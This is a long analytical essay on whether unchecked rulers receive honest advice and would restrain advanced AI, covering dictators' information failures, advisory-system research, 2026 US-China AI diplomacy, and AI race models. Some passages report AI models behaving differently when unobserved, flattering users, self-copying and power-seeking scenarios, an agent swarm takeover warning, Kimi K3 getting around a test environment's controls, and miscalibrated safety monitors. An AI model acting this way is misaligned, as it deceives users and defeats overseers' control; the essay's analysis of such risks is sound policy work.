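DVIDS's *New Report Provides Insights into Saddam Hussein Regime*, a US military news item on a study of the regime, reports that commanders and ministry heads lied to Saddam about what their forces could do, and that he and his inner circle came to believe their own propaganda. He regarded the 1991 Gulf War as a great victory because he had stood up to 33 countries. At a CFR meeting with two of the study's authors, the moderator said Saddam had believed that the United States would never invade, or would soon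 leave if it did.

Saddam also avoided advice that was available to him. Scholars quoted in the Washington Institute's *Captured Documents* describe him as his own intelligence analyst, which often led him to misunderstand American and Iranian aims. His advisers believed their survival depended on never giving him bad news. Tariq Aziz, his former foreign minister, recalled that it "didn't pay to be too popular or smart" around him. In 1990 he told his leadership council about the invasion of Kuwait only four hours before troops crossed the border. The withholding of bad news therefore explains his overconfidence in 2003 better than it explains the invasion of Kuwait, because he left almost nobody time to object to the invasion.

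Documents and recordings from the time are the strongest of these sources because the people in them didn't know how events would turn out. *A Survey of Saddam’s Audio Files 1978–2001* (Woods, Palkki and colleagues, 2010) covers more than two decades of tapes, but the tapes capture only what advisers dared to say in front of Saddam. The interviews help show what they withheld, but are weaker evidence because a prisoner talking to Americans had a strong incentive to claim that he had known better. Together, the records are strong evidence that officials hid bad news, but much weaker evidence that the truth would have changed Saddam's mind.

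### Stalin in 1941

In the months before Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, Soviet spies, border troops and foreign governments all reported that an attack was coming, and many of their warnings reached Joseph Stalin. On 17 June the head of state security sent him a report from an informant in the headquarters of the German air force. Stalin scrawled an obscenity on it and accused the informant of spreading disinformation.

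Fear affected the conclusions subordinates drew more than the facts they reported. In March 1941 Filipp Golikov, the head of military intelligence, sent Stalin a largely accurate account of German plans, then advised him to treat reports that war would come that spring as British or German disinformation. Stalin's police had shot several earlier heads of the agency.

Stalin had some grounds for doubting the warnings of a German attack. Predicted dates had passed without one, Germany was spreading false explanations for its troop movements, and Britain wanted the Soviet Union in the war. He refused to put the border forces on full alert because he feared provoking Hitler, and the order he approved on the last night came too late for most units. He was trying to avoid war, so this is an unusually clear case of a ruler running an enormous risk without any appetite for it.

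Russia published many of the intelligence reports in the 1990s, some with Stalin's handwriting, so historians know fairly well which reports he received. They know less about his reasoning, and much of the testimony about it comes from generals who wrote after his death and had their own failures to excuse.

### Putin before the invasion of Ukraine

Nobody outside the Kremlin has comparable files on Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The only direct record is the broadcast of a Security Council meeting three days earlier, at which Vladimir Putin asked officials one by one whether to recognize two separatist regions. Sergei Naryshkin, the head of foreign intelligence, stumbled over his answer, and Putin told him to speak plainly. The broadcast is good evidence of how nervous senior officials were on camera, but Putin staged the meeting, and nobody there discussed whether a full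 invasion would succeed.

Accounts of the private advice Putin received come mostly from Russia's opponents. The Washington Post reported in August 2022 that the FSB, Russia's main security service, had assured the Kremlin that Ukraine's government would fall quickly, although polls the FSB had received suggested that many Ukrainians would resist. The newspaper relied heavily on Ukrainian and Western officials. American officials said in March 2022 that Putin's advisers were too afraid to tell him how badly the war was going. The officials may well have been right, but they also had an interest in making Putin distrust his advisers.

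Subordinates' fear is a plausible explanation for the Kremlin's mistaken expectation of a quick victory in Ukraine, but many US officials without that fear also expected Kyiv to fall within days. American intelligence agencies had correctly predicted the invasion itself. But three weeks before it began, a retired Russian colonel, Mikhail Khodarenok, published a newspaper article that Putin could have read, warning that Ukrainians would fight and that a quick victory was a fantasy.

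### Jost's study of advisers and miscalculation

Saddam, Stalin and Putin are famous partly because they miscalculated, so their cases can't show how often unchecked rulers get good advice. *Bureaucracies at War* (Jost 2024) compares 152 countries from 1946 to 2015. In the post-war period, governments failed to achieve their goals in more than half of the international crises they started.

Jost sorts governments by how diplomats, soldiers and intelligence officers advise the leader. In integrated systems, they all take part in the leader's discussions and can check each other's claims. In siloed systems, each agency reports upward but can't see what the others report. In fragmented systems, the leader decides largely without them. Governments with integrated systems were significantly less likely to start crises that ended in failure. In *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy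 Decision-Making*, a review of Jost's book, Mastro (2025) writes that the biggest contribution of the book's statistical analysis is the finding that the design of these institutions predicts crisis decisions better than regime type does.

Advice to a single unchecked ruler can vary widely, as it did in China under Mao Zedong. In the spring of 1962 Mao learned that Chiang Kai-shek, the Nationalist leader on Taiwan, was planning an attack on the mainland. Jost recounts in ChinaTalk's *CCP Wartime Decisionmaking* that party, military and diplomatic officials discussed the threat candidly. The Foreign Ministry suspected that Chiang was acting without American support and asked the Americans through their ambassador in Warsaw. President Kennedy approved a reassuring reply, and Mao, who had used force over Taiwan twice before, did not attack.

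By 1969 Mao had wrecked the same system in the Cultural Revolution. He ordered an ambush of Soviet troops on the border, expecting the Soviet Union to back down, but it escalated and by autumn was making veiled nuclear threats. Soviet records from before the ambush contain no sign of a planned attack, so Mao had created the danger he feared. Jost argues that officials in such a system try to guess what the leader believes instead of finding out what is true. If they can't guess, they write something bland enough to be safe whatever happens.

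A ruler can be worse off with frightened advisers than with none. He could avoid this by ignoring their good news, but Jost argues that people enjoy hearing that they are right and don't discount it nearly enough.

Institutionalized leaders can shut out their advisers too. Before President Lyndon Johnson escalated the war in Vietnam in 1965, American war games had repeatedly forecast that escalation would not stop North Vietnam from supporting the insurgency in the South. Johnson distrusted the bureaucracy and made decisions at informal lunches. Jost also finds serious miscalculations under China's non-personalist leaders after Mao, including the 1979 invasion of Vietnam. Jost's earlier lecture, *Institutional Origins of Miscalculation in Chinese Foreign Policy* (2021), attributed China's past misjudgements to relations between leaders and advisers rather than to weak accountability.

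These findings weaken the link between personalist rule and bad information but don't eliminate it. According to Jost, leaders shut out officials who seem able and willing to harm them politically, and a ruler who could fall to a coup has more to fear from well-informed officials than a leader who could only lose an election. Nearly two in five leaders since 1946 also changed their advisory system from one type to another. Mastro suggests that Donald Trump, who focuses on domestic affairs and distrusts the bureaucracy, is creating a fragmented system in the United States. ChinaTalk describes China's institutions under Xi Jinping as siloed.

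Leaders choose their own advisory systems, so comparing 1962 with 1969 may not isolate the effect of advice. Mao was more fearful and more ideological in 1969, and he might have ordered the ambush even if he had consulted the Foreign Ministry. Mastro adds that officials often lack good information and that leaders fit accurate reports into what they already believe, as Stalin did.

### How Washington misled itself about Iraq

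The American government made its own large mistake about Saddam. In October 2002 its intelligence agencies jointly concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

Nobody in the US intelligence agencies expected prison for disagreeing about Iraq's weapons. The State Department's intelligence office rejected the nuclear claim in writing, and experts at the Energy Department doubted that the aluminium tubes Iraq had bought were for enriching uranium. But the agencies all strongly assumed that Saddam was hiding something, and their leaders knew what the White House wanted. The National Security Archive recounts that the CIA's leadership eagerly joined the campaign for war, giving Congress and the public glossy reports that exaggerated the threat.

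A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that US intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons. It found no evidence that politicians had made analysts change their conclusions, but it found a climate that discouraged doubt. Ambition and shared assumptions can evidently distort advice about as badly as fear does. Institutionalized rule made more difference afterwards, because the Senate and the commission published what had gone wrong within about two years of the invasion. Such inquiries could help a great deal after a near miss with AI, but would be little help after a catastrophe.

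### Whether warnings about a dangerous AI model would reach the top

A warning might start with an engineer who notices that a model behaves differently when it seems to be unobserved. The news would have to pass through a manager, the head of the company, a ministry and the ruler's private office. If each passes it on 80 percent of the time, the ruler hears it 41 percent of the time. If fear cuts each figure to 50 percent, he hears it only 6 percent of the time. A second, separate route of the same length would raise the 41 percent to 65 percent, but if everyone on both routes is afraid, it would help little, raising the 6 percent only to 12 percent.

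After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China set up a computer system that let hospitals report unusual infections directly to Beijing, bypassing local officials who might be afraid to pass on bad news. The New York Times reported in 2020 that when the first Covid-19 cases appeared in Wuhan, hospitals deferred to local officials, who kept cases out of the system.

Warnings about AI may be easier to suppress than warnings about disease, because the evidence is often ambiguous. An engineer can truthfully call a strange test result inconclusive, much as Golikov passed on the facts but softened their meaning. Private companies in democracies also have commercial reasons to play down warnings. Their employees can go to a journalist, a court or a legislator more safely than people under a personalist ruler can, but someone with power still has to act on the warning.

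Fear can also lead subordinates to exaggerate danger. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that local officials in a dictatorship under-report trouble when their superiors demand stability and inflate threats when their superiors demand vigilance. If a ruler made it known that he feared losing control of AI, his subordinates might bring him every alarming result they could find, and he would then hold AI back more than the evidence justified. Bad information therefore reinforces whatever a ruler already believes, which could bear out either of the two competing predictions about dictators and AI.

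Automatic monitoring would not remove the problem. A monitor for rare AI misbehaviour would produce mostly false alarms, as a system that looks for rare plotters does, and somebody would have to set its alarm threshold. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this choice the calibration dilemma. An official whom the ruler blamed for delaying a prized project would have a reason to raise the threshold, and the ruler would then see a reassuringly low number of alarms.

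Officials can also abuse such systems. During the pandemic, China used a health-code app to control who could travel. In 2022, local officials in Henan reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest.

### AI as an adviser

A ruler might hope to learn from AI what his ministers won't tell him. A chatbot has no career or family to protect, and he can question it without revealing his doubts to anyone.

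Chatbots flatter people for other reasons. Developers train them partly on human ratings, and Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that raters sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it made the chatbot excessively flattering. Later that year, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. In their experiments, participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends, and they trusted that model more. The experiments didn't study rulers, but the result fits Jost's view that people fail to discount agreeable advice.

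Developers can train AI models to flatter less, and a well-trained one could easily give better advice than a terrified minister. Under personalist rule, however, the engineers who build the ruler's AI adviser also have careers and families to protect. He might blame them for a warning that his AI programme was dangerous, so they would have a reason to tone down the model's advice before he used it.

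The ruler's AI adviser would also learn from whatever officials had dared to write. In a study of Chinese censorship excerpted on Marginal Revolution, Eddie Yang calls the loss of information in such data the "digital dictator's dilemma". Yang reports that more data does not easily fix the problem, although the existence of the free world can help. The adviser could likewise learn about the general dangers of advanced AI from foreign research, but not about a failed safety test in one of the ruler's own laboratories.

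## What today's rulers have said and done about advanced AI

Xi Jinping and Donald Trump have both spoken publicly about whether people could lose control of AI. Xi, whose rule is now close to personalist, has called for caution, while Trump, whom Congress, courts and voters can still restrain, has mocked the danger. These statements are weaker evidence than they seem for the prediction that unchecked rulers will hold AI back, because each leader's actions differ from his words, and because China is somewhat behind in the technology and would gain from an American slowdown.

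Public statements are also weak evidence of private belief. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Xi privately takes loss of control seriously. A worried ruler would almost certainly say that AI must stay under human control (95 percent), but an unworried one would probably say so too (80 percent), since it is easy to say and pleases foreign governments. Hearing the statement should therefore raise the estimate only to 54 percent. If a worried ruler had a 20 percent chance of halting a major AI project over safety and an unworried one had a 2 percent chance, seeing a halt would raise the estimate from 50 to 91 percent. Seeing no halt would lower it only to about 45 percent, because even worried rulers seldom make such a large sacrifice.

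### China's warnings about loss of control

Chinese regulators described the risk of losing control of AI almost two years before Xi's best-known remark about it. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces the idea to a safety framework that China's internet regulator oversaw in September 2024. Its drafters could not rule out that future AI might obtain resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added that a sudden leap in the AI's intelligence might come first, and made preventing loss of control a principle of governance. A later commentary on the regulator's website said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

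In July 2026 Xi told a conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". The concern may have reached him from technical experts, which would be a mildly encouraging sign about the information he receives. However, passing on a general warning about future AI is safe because it doesn't require blaming anyone.

These statements fit the prediction of restraint, but they don't oblige anyone to stop anything. Chinese regulators came closer to action in May 2026, when they issued guidelines on AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over what an agent decides. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" among the security risks. They would help against a disobedient system, but a government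 worried only about faulty products would also want most of these measures. Chinese standards let developers commission outside safety assessments, but Beijing has not proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies.

China also dismissed a call by American AI executives in September 2026 to slow the pace of AI development, and the state newspaper Global Times called the idea a "Cold War" tactic. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims to spread AI through most of the economy by 2030. China's refusal to slow down fits the prediction that an unchecked ruler will gamble, though an institutionalized government in China's position, second place, might also refuse to avoid falling further behind.

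Xi wants China to develop AI quickly and wants people to control the result. His position resembles that of Mao, who took great risks to get nuclear weapons and then kept them under tight control. Xi can have both speed and control only if researchers find a technical way to keep advanced AI under human control.

### Chen Yixin's six risks

On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister in charge of China's main civilian intelligence agency, published an essay on the dangers of AI. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that he listed six main risks, including a threat to the security of the political regime. The essay does not mention human extinction, as Catherine Thorbecke notes in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026). Chen's top concern was that deepfakes and influence campaigns could ruin social stability.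 His next was that cyberthreats would make it easier to steal sensitive data.

Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA*, concludes that the Communist Party worries mostly about its own control of politics. Puel also notes that Chinese technology executives have said little about runaway AI, while their American counterparts have warned about it. The Chinese executives may be less worried, or they may be afraid to contradict the government; their reticence is consistent with both explanations.

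The essay is good evidence that one powerful ministry sees danger to the regime as a major risk of AI. It is weaker evidence of Xi's views, because protecting the regime is Chen's job and an energy minister might have ranked the risks differently. Chen also repeated phrases from Xi's Shanghai speech, which an ambitious official would do whatever his own views were.

Chen's fears would lead to limits only on uses of AI that threaten the party. He also warned that advanced American models, such as Anthropic's Mythos, could endanger China's critical infrastructure. That gives Beijing a reason to strengthen its defences and build comparable models sooner.

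### Trump's rejection of a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on companies and governments to slow the growth of AI's capabilities. He warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet (Garekar, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, 2026). Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with him. Altman also put off OpenAI's stock-market listing until at least 2027 because of safety concerns, according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026).

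Trump rejected the idea the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports his reasoning that the United States leads China and "whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that the government could add guardrails, but said critics were raising "things that won't happen". A day later he called the warnings a hoax. He wrote on social media that the only safeguard the country needs is a "strong and smart (high IQ) president", which is a personalist view of safety, even though the United States has institutionalized rule.

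The episode shows that open warnings don't guarantee caution. People could warn Trump about the danger without risking prison, and those who did ran the companies that build the systems. He doubted their motives, asking when an industry had ever sought regulation that could bankrupt it. David Sacks, formerly his chief adviser on AI, suspected that Amodei wanted rules that would hold back newer rivals, and added that any company frightened by its own models was free to slow down alone. The suspicion is reasonable, since companies do sometimes seek rules that hurt competitors, but it doesn't explain why several competitors would exaggerate the same danger. And a company that slows down alone may lose its place to one that doesn't.

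If Trump means what he says, he thinks the danger is low rather than being unusually willing to accept it. His remark about winning adds a reason to proceed even if the danger were real, since he might expect China to be more careless with the technology or to use it against the United States.

Trump calls the warnings a hoax, but his administration's actions are less one-sided. The administration revoked its predecessor's main order on AI oversight in January 2025, and in June 2026 Trump signed an order that lets companies decide whether the government reviews their new models. That same month, however, the White House banned two of Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for about two weeks because officials feared that users could get around the safeguards against hacking. This is the clearest recent case of a government halting a leading AI model. The ban was about misuse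 by people, so it doesn't show that anyone in the White House feared losing control of the models.

### Who can overrule the president on AI

Most checks on a president are better at stopping him from acting than at making him act, so a president who wants no new AI rules can usually get his way by doing nothing. Courts can strike down an order that exceeds his legal powers, but they can't write AI safety rules that Congress has never passed. The June ban had to rely on export-control law because the country has no federal law on AI safety.

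Congress could pass rules on AI and override a veto with a two-thirds vote in both houses. In September 2026 Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, wanted to slow development. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker, favoured some safety measures but opposed a moratorium, arguing that China would overtake the United States. Neither proposed concrete steps, and even narrow AI bills had failed in earlier years. Some of those who could restrain the leader shared his aim, as in Argentina's junta.

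States have done more. California passed a law in 2025 that requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. New York passed a similar law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on enforcing state AI laws, but in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. A judge could therefore weaken the strictest American rules on AI, even though courts are supposed to help check a reckless president.

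Voters may have had some effect on Trump's position. Republicans lost control of Congress in the November 2026 elections. Later that month, asked about working with Democrats on AI, Trump said he would not veto reasonable safeguards, according to News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026). He still objected to any that would destroy trillions of dollars in value. This sounds softer than his September remarks, but he had mentioned guardrails then too, and what he considers reasonable will be unclear until a bill reaches him.

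### The summits in Washington and Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that on the morning of the Washington talks, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was also China's position. Xi then spoke at the White House of keeping AI under human control, but he did not ask for a limit on either country's development, so Trump's account of China's position could still be accurate.

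The summit produced one practical measure, a channel for handling AI incidents, which both governments announced (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The White House also announced a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the name the two leaders had agreed to use for AI. It did not explain what would count as an incident (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said the dialogue must not drift towards global governance. As the summit ended, Trump told reporters that he would not put "brakes" on AI or combine efforts with China, because "we're leading by a lot" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

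China and the United States gave different accounts of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. It includes Trump's views on Taiwan but not on AI, and mentions no joint AI rules. Trump gave the American account in interviews, one of which the White House promoted in *ICYMI* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports that he told NBC that he and Xi thought some minimum guardrails would be good but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. Before the meeting, he had told other Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed "globalist regulation" of AI.

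Xi and President Joe Biden had made a firmer commitment earlier, in November 2024, when they agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments recorded the agreement. The pledge was easy to make, since neither leader wanted to hand that decision to a machine, but it addressed a specific use of AI.

We can learn little from either summit about which type of ruler is more cautious, because both men gave up very little by talking and opening a channel. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, which slows a rival without slowing American companies. Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). An understanding that rests on two men could lapse when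 either leaves office, and Trump's term ends in January 2029.

### Russia, the Gulf monarchies and North Korea

Putin told Russian students in 2017 that whoever led in AI would become the ruler of the world, a view close to Trump's. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a United Nations resolution to hold talks on autonomous weapons, and only Russia, North Korea and Belarus voted against it. Putin, Trump and Xi declared together in Shenzhen that nuclear war must never be fought. None of the main points Reuters lists in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) are about AI.

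Kim Jong Un has been just as enthusiastic. In March 2025 North Korean state media showed him inspecting attack drones that used AI, and reported that he wanted drones and AI to have top priority in modernizing the armed forces. Both rulers fit the prediction of gambling better than the prediction of restraint. But neither country has a leading AI company, so they are risking the hasty use of AI in weapons rather than the creation of a system that nobody can control.

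The Gulf monarchies have shown their intentions mainly through spending. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi designed for five gigawatts of power, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser and the president's brother, chairs G42, the country's main AI company. Rulers have traditionally put relatives in charge to guard against disloyal subordinates, so the Emirates' rulers may be pursuing AI eagerly while protecting themselves from the people who run it, though this does not protect them from the AI itself. The spending is weak evidence that they are willing to risk catastrophe, because much of it pays for computers that run American models.

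Of these governments, China's has given the most detailed public warnings about losing control of advanced AI, and China is the only one of the countries with companies near the frontier. A ruler may start to think about this risk only when his own country could build such AI. If so, Xi's caution may reflect China's technical position more than his kind of rule.

### Telling fear for the regime from fear of catastrophe

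The details of a ruler's policies, unlike his speeches, might show whether he fears for his regime or fears that AI will escape control.

| Evidence | If he mainly fears for the regime | If he mainly fears catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Testing rules | Companies test what a model tells the public about politics | Companies test whether a model can deceive, copy itself or resist being switched off, even if the public never uses it |
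| Halted projects | He stops popular chatbots and apps | He stops the training of highly capable models, including his own army's |
| Spending | He pays for censorship and surveillance | He pays for research on controlling AI and shares it with rivals |

China's testing rules fit the middle column better. Since 2023 companies have had to assess the security of chatbots before offering them to the public, and much of the assessment concerns forbidden political content. The 2023 rules don't cover a model that a company uses only internally, although a dangerous system could escape before anyone released it. The 2026 guidelines on agents are the main evidence for the right-hand column. In the United States, California requires the largest developers to send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. This law is closer to what someone afraid of catastrophe would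 want, but it came from a state legislature, not the president.

China has no well-known equivalent of the American ban on Anthropic's models, though at least one incident could have prompted one. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the controls of a test environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute. If Chinese regulators publicly made Moonshot hold back its next model until it had fixed the problem, that would be much better evidence of fear of catastrophe than another speech. A secret order would be just as good a precaution, but it wouldn't give outsiders that evidence.

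Spending is the hardest to compare, partly because of language. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a budget for AI *anquan* could pay for research on AI systems that don't follow instructions, for defences against hackers or for censorship. The same ambiguity affects Xi's words in Shenzhen. Xinhua's English version refers to AI's "safety risks", while News Made Clear's summary of the Chinese embassy's version uses "security risks".

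The new incident channel could provide a better test of how much a government fears AI than any of these. A government that used it to admit that its own system had escaped would be accepting embarrassment and giving a rival useful information in order to limit the danger. A personalist ruler would also be revealing to his own officials that he had lost control of something. Using the channel only to complain about foreign hackers would reveal little.

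## Race models and experiments: does competition outweigh regime type?

The American and Chinese governments have both refused to slow AI development, although their leaders face very different checks. One explanation is race pressure, the incentive to move faster and spend less on safety because a rival may get there first. If that pressure is strong enough, any ruler would give in to it, and it would hardly matter whether colleagues or voters could remove him.

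### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Teams value their own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

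Each team picks the safety level that serves it best, given what the others do. If nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, each of n teams chooses

s = μ/(en),

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. Extra rivals and greater enmity both reduce safety. A higher μ raises it, because cutting corners gains little when capability mostly decides the race.

The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 1.

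| Race | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Knowledge is dangerous in this model because teams use it to judge when a risk is worth taking. A team that knows it is weak cuts corners to have any chance of winning, and two teams that know they are close cut corners to get ahead. No team wants a disaster or misjudges the odds. The model has no rulers, so it can't show whether one kind of leader would race more recklessly than another.

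### The gap between rivals and what each knows

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models two states that choose between deploying a risky technology now and waiting until they understand it better. A state that is behind deploys early if the rivalry is bitter and its technology is good enough to give it a real chance of winning. If the rivalry is milder, or the state is too far behind, it waits unless it catches up. A close race can therefore be safer than one in which the trailing state still has a real chance, because a state that has caught up can compete while taking less risk. China is close enough behind the United States to have such a chance, so in this model whether it deploys early depends largely on how bitter the rivalry is.

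In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. A state that leads by d wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−md)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning if m is 1, 62 percent if m is 5 and 99 percent if m is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, since a small sacrifice of safety buys a large improvement in the odds.

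Openness about capabilities is riskier than secrecy only in highly decisive races. In other races it helps, because a weak state that can see how far behind it is will stop cutting corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effects of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s, when Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. When the Americans discovered the truth in 1961, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. A personalist ruler whose officials exaggerate the progress of his AI programme could alarm a rival in the same way without meaning to bluff.

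In a short extension on regime type, Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do, because democracies take more care to avoid casualties in war. In the model, races among autocracies are then more dangerous, and a democracy chooses less safety against an autocracy than against another democracy. These results follow from the assumption, so they aren't evidence for it. The extension doesn't distinguish personalist rulers from other autocrats, and the assumption is least convincing for a disaster that would kill the ruler too.

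### Adding a ruler to the race

An example with invented numbers shows where the ruler could make a difference. Speeding up an AI programme raises a state's chance of winning by 0.2 and the chance of catastrophe by 0.05. The stake is how much better the ruler thinks winning would be than losing. The ruler speeds up if

0.2 × stake > 0.05 × cost of catastrophe.

| Stake | Cost of catastrophe | Expected gain | Expected loss | Choice |
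|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 300 | 10 | 15 | Wait |
| 100 | 300 | 20 | 15 | Speed up |
| 100 | 500 | 20 | 25 | Wait |

Suppose a race raises the stake to 100 for every ruler. All those who put the potential loss at 300 now speed up, including any who would have waited when they saw a stake of only 50. A ruler who puts the loss at 500 still waits. Competition has given rulers the same stake, but they can still act differently because their estimates of the loss differ.

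A fiercer race could remove those as well, since a stake above 125 would make even the more fearful ruler speed up. Advisers who understated the danger could also remove them.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that a higher risk of shared catastrophe doesn't deter rational actors from racing, even when the expected value of deploying the technology is negative. In the simplest case, a rival will go ahead whenever the ruler waits, and is just as likely to cause the catastrophe. Waiting then doesn't reduce the risk, so the ruler goes ahead for the gain of 20. If waiting prevented half of the added risk, the fearful ruler would weigh that gain against an expected loss of 12.5 and still go ahead. His caution affects his choice only if he believes that waiting would make the world much safer.

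The same paper argues that well-designed private liability could deter unsafe deployment. A developer that would have to pay for an accident has a reason to hold back regardless of what its rivals do. But liability deters only if it can be enforced, and a personalist ruler could exempt his own programme or a favoured company.

### An experiment on falling behind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) examines whether people cut corners under competitive pressure. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 finished. Participants played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending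 after each one.

Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, but could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the winner's share of Unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

Taking some risk could raise a player's expected score even when the maximum risk was 90 percent. Over nine rounds against a rival who always plays Safe, a player who also always plays Safe expects 59 points. Playing Unsafe once would win the whole prize at a 10 percent risk, which raises the expected score to 99 points. Playing Unsafe in every round would lower it to about 12.

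Neither of the main preregistered predictions held up. Participants chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent, and their choices in a separate gambling task did not predict how they raced. A group added later, with a maximum risk of 10 percent, chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. The difference is about a third of a standard deviation, but the groups played months apart and differed in nationality. South Africans made up 69 percent of the later group and 23 percent of the group with the 60 percent maximum.

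After these predictions failed, the researchers devised new analyses covering 2,888 choices by 338 people. A participant's odds of playing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high when the opponent had just done so, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to 70 percent. In a model that allows for some pairs being more reckless throughout, the ratio falls to between 1.3 and 1.8, depending on the participant's own last choice.

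The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a participant was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. This result is only just statistically significant, and it loses significance without participants' first choices. But the estimates suggest that after choosing Unsafe, participants were somewhat more likely to choose it again if they were further ahead.

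Experiments with lay participants can show that a race makes people with no special appetite for risk cut corners, which supports the view that competition matters. But these participants were playing for a few pounds, had no advisers, and could not cause a disaster that hurt anyone else, so we can't infer from their behavior how much competition affects rulers. The experiment also gave everyone the same powers, so it could not compare types of rule. Researchers could come closer by making some participants answer to a group that could overrule or replace them, but the participants still would not have had to compete for the top position in a government, as rulers have.

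### Truman, Stalin and the hydrogen bomb

The hydrogen bomb is a rare case of an institutionalized leader and a personalist one facing the same choice about a dangerous technology at almost the same time. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, President Harry Truman had to decide whether to develop a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful. That October, a committee of scientists under J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, unanimously advised against a crash programme. Most of its members warned that such a bomb could become a weapon of genocide. Most of the commissioners in charge of atomic energy were also opposed.

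Military leaders and influential members of Congress wanted a hydrogen bomb. On 31 January 1950 Truman met three senior advisers for about seven minutes and asked whether the Russians could build one. They said yes, and he decided to go ahead.

Soviet physicists had been studying hydrogen weapons for several years when Joseph Stalin's government ordered them in February 1950 to develop specific designs. There is no record of a Soviet adviser arguing against the weapon itself. Pyotr Kapitsa, a leading physicist, had lost his posts in 1946 after complaining about how Stalin's police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, ran the atomic project. The United States tested a hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear bomb in August 1953, five months after Stalin died.

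Truman and Stalin both went ahead with the hydrogen bomb, although Truman heard strong objections and Stalin apparently heard none. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Stalin and Beria would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. If so, Truman could not have stopped the Soviet programme by holding back.

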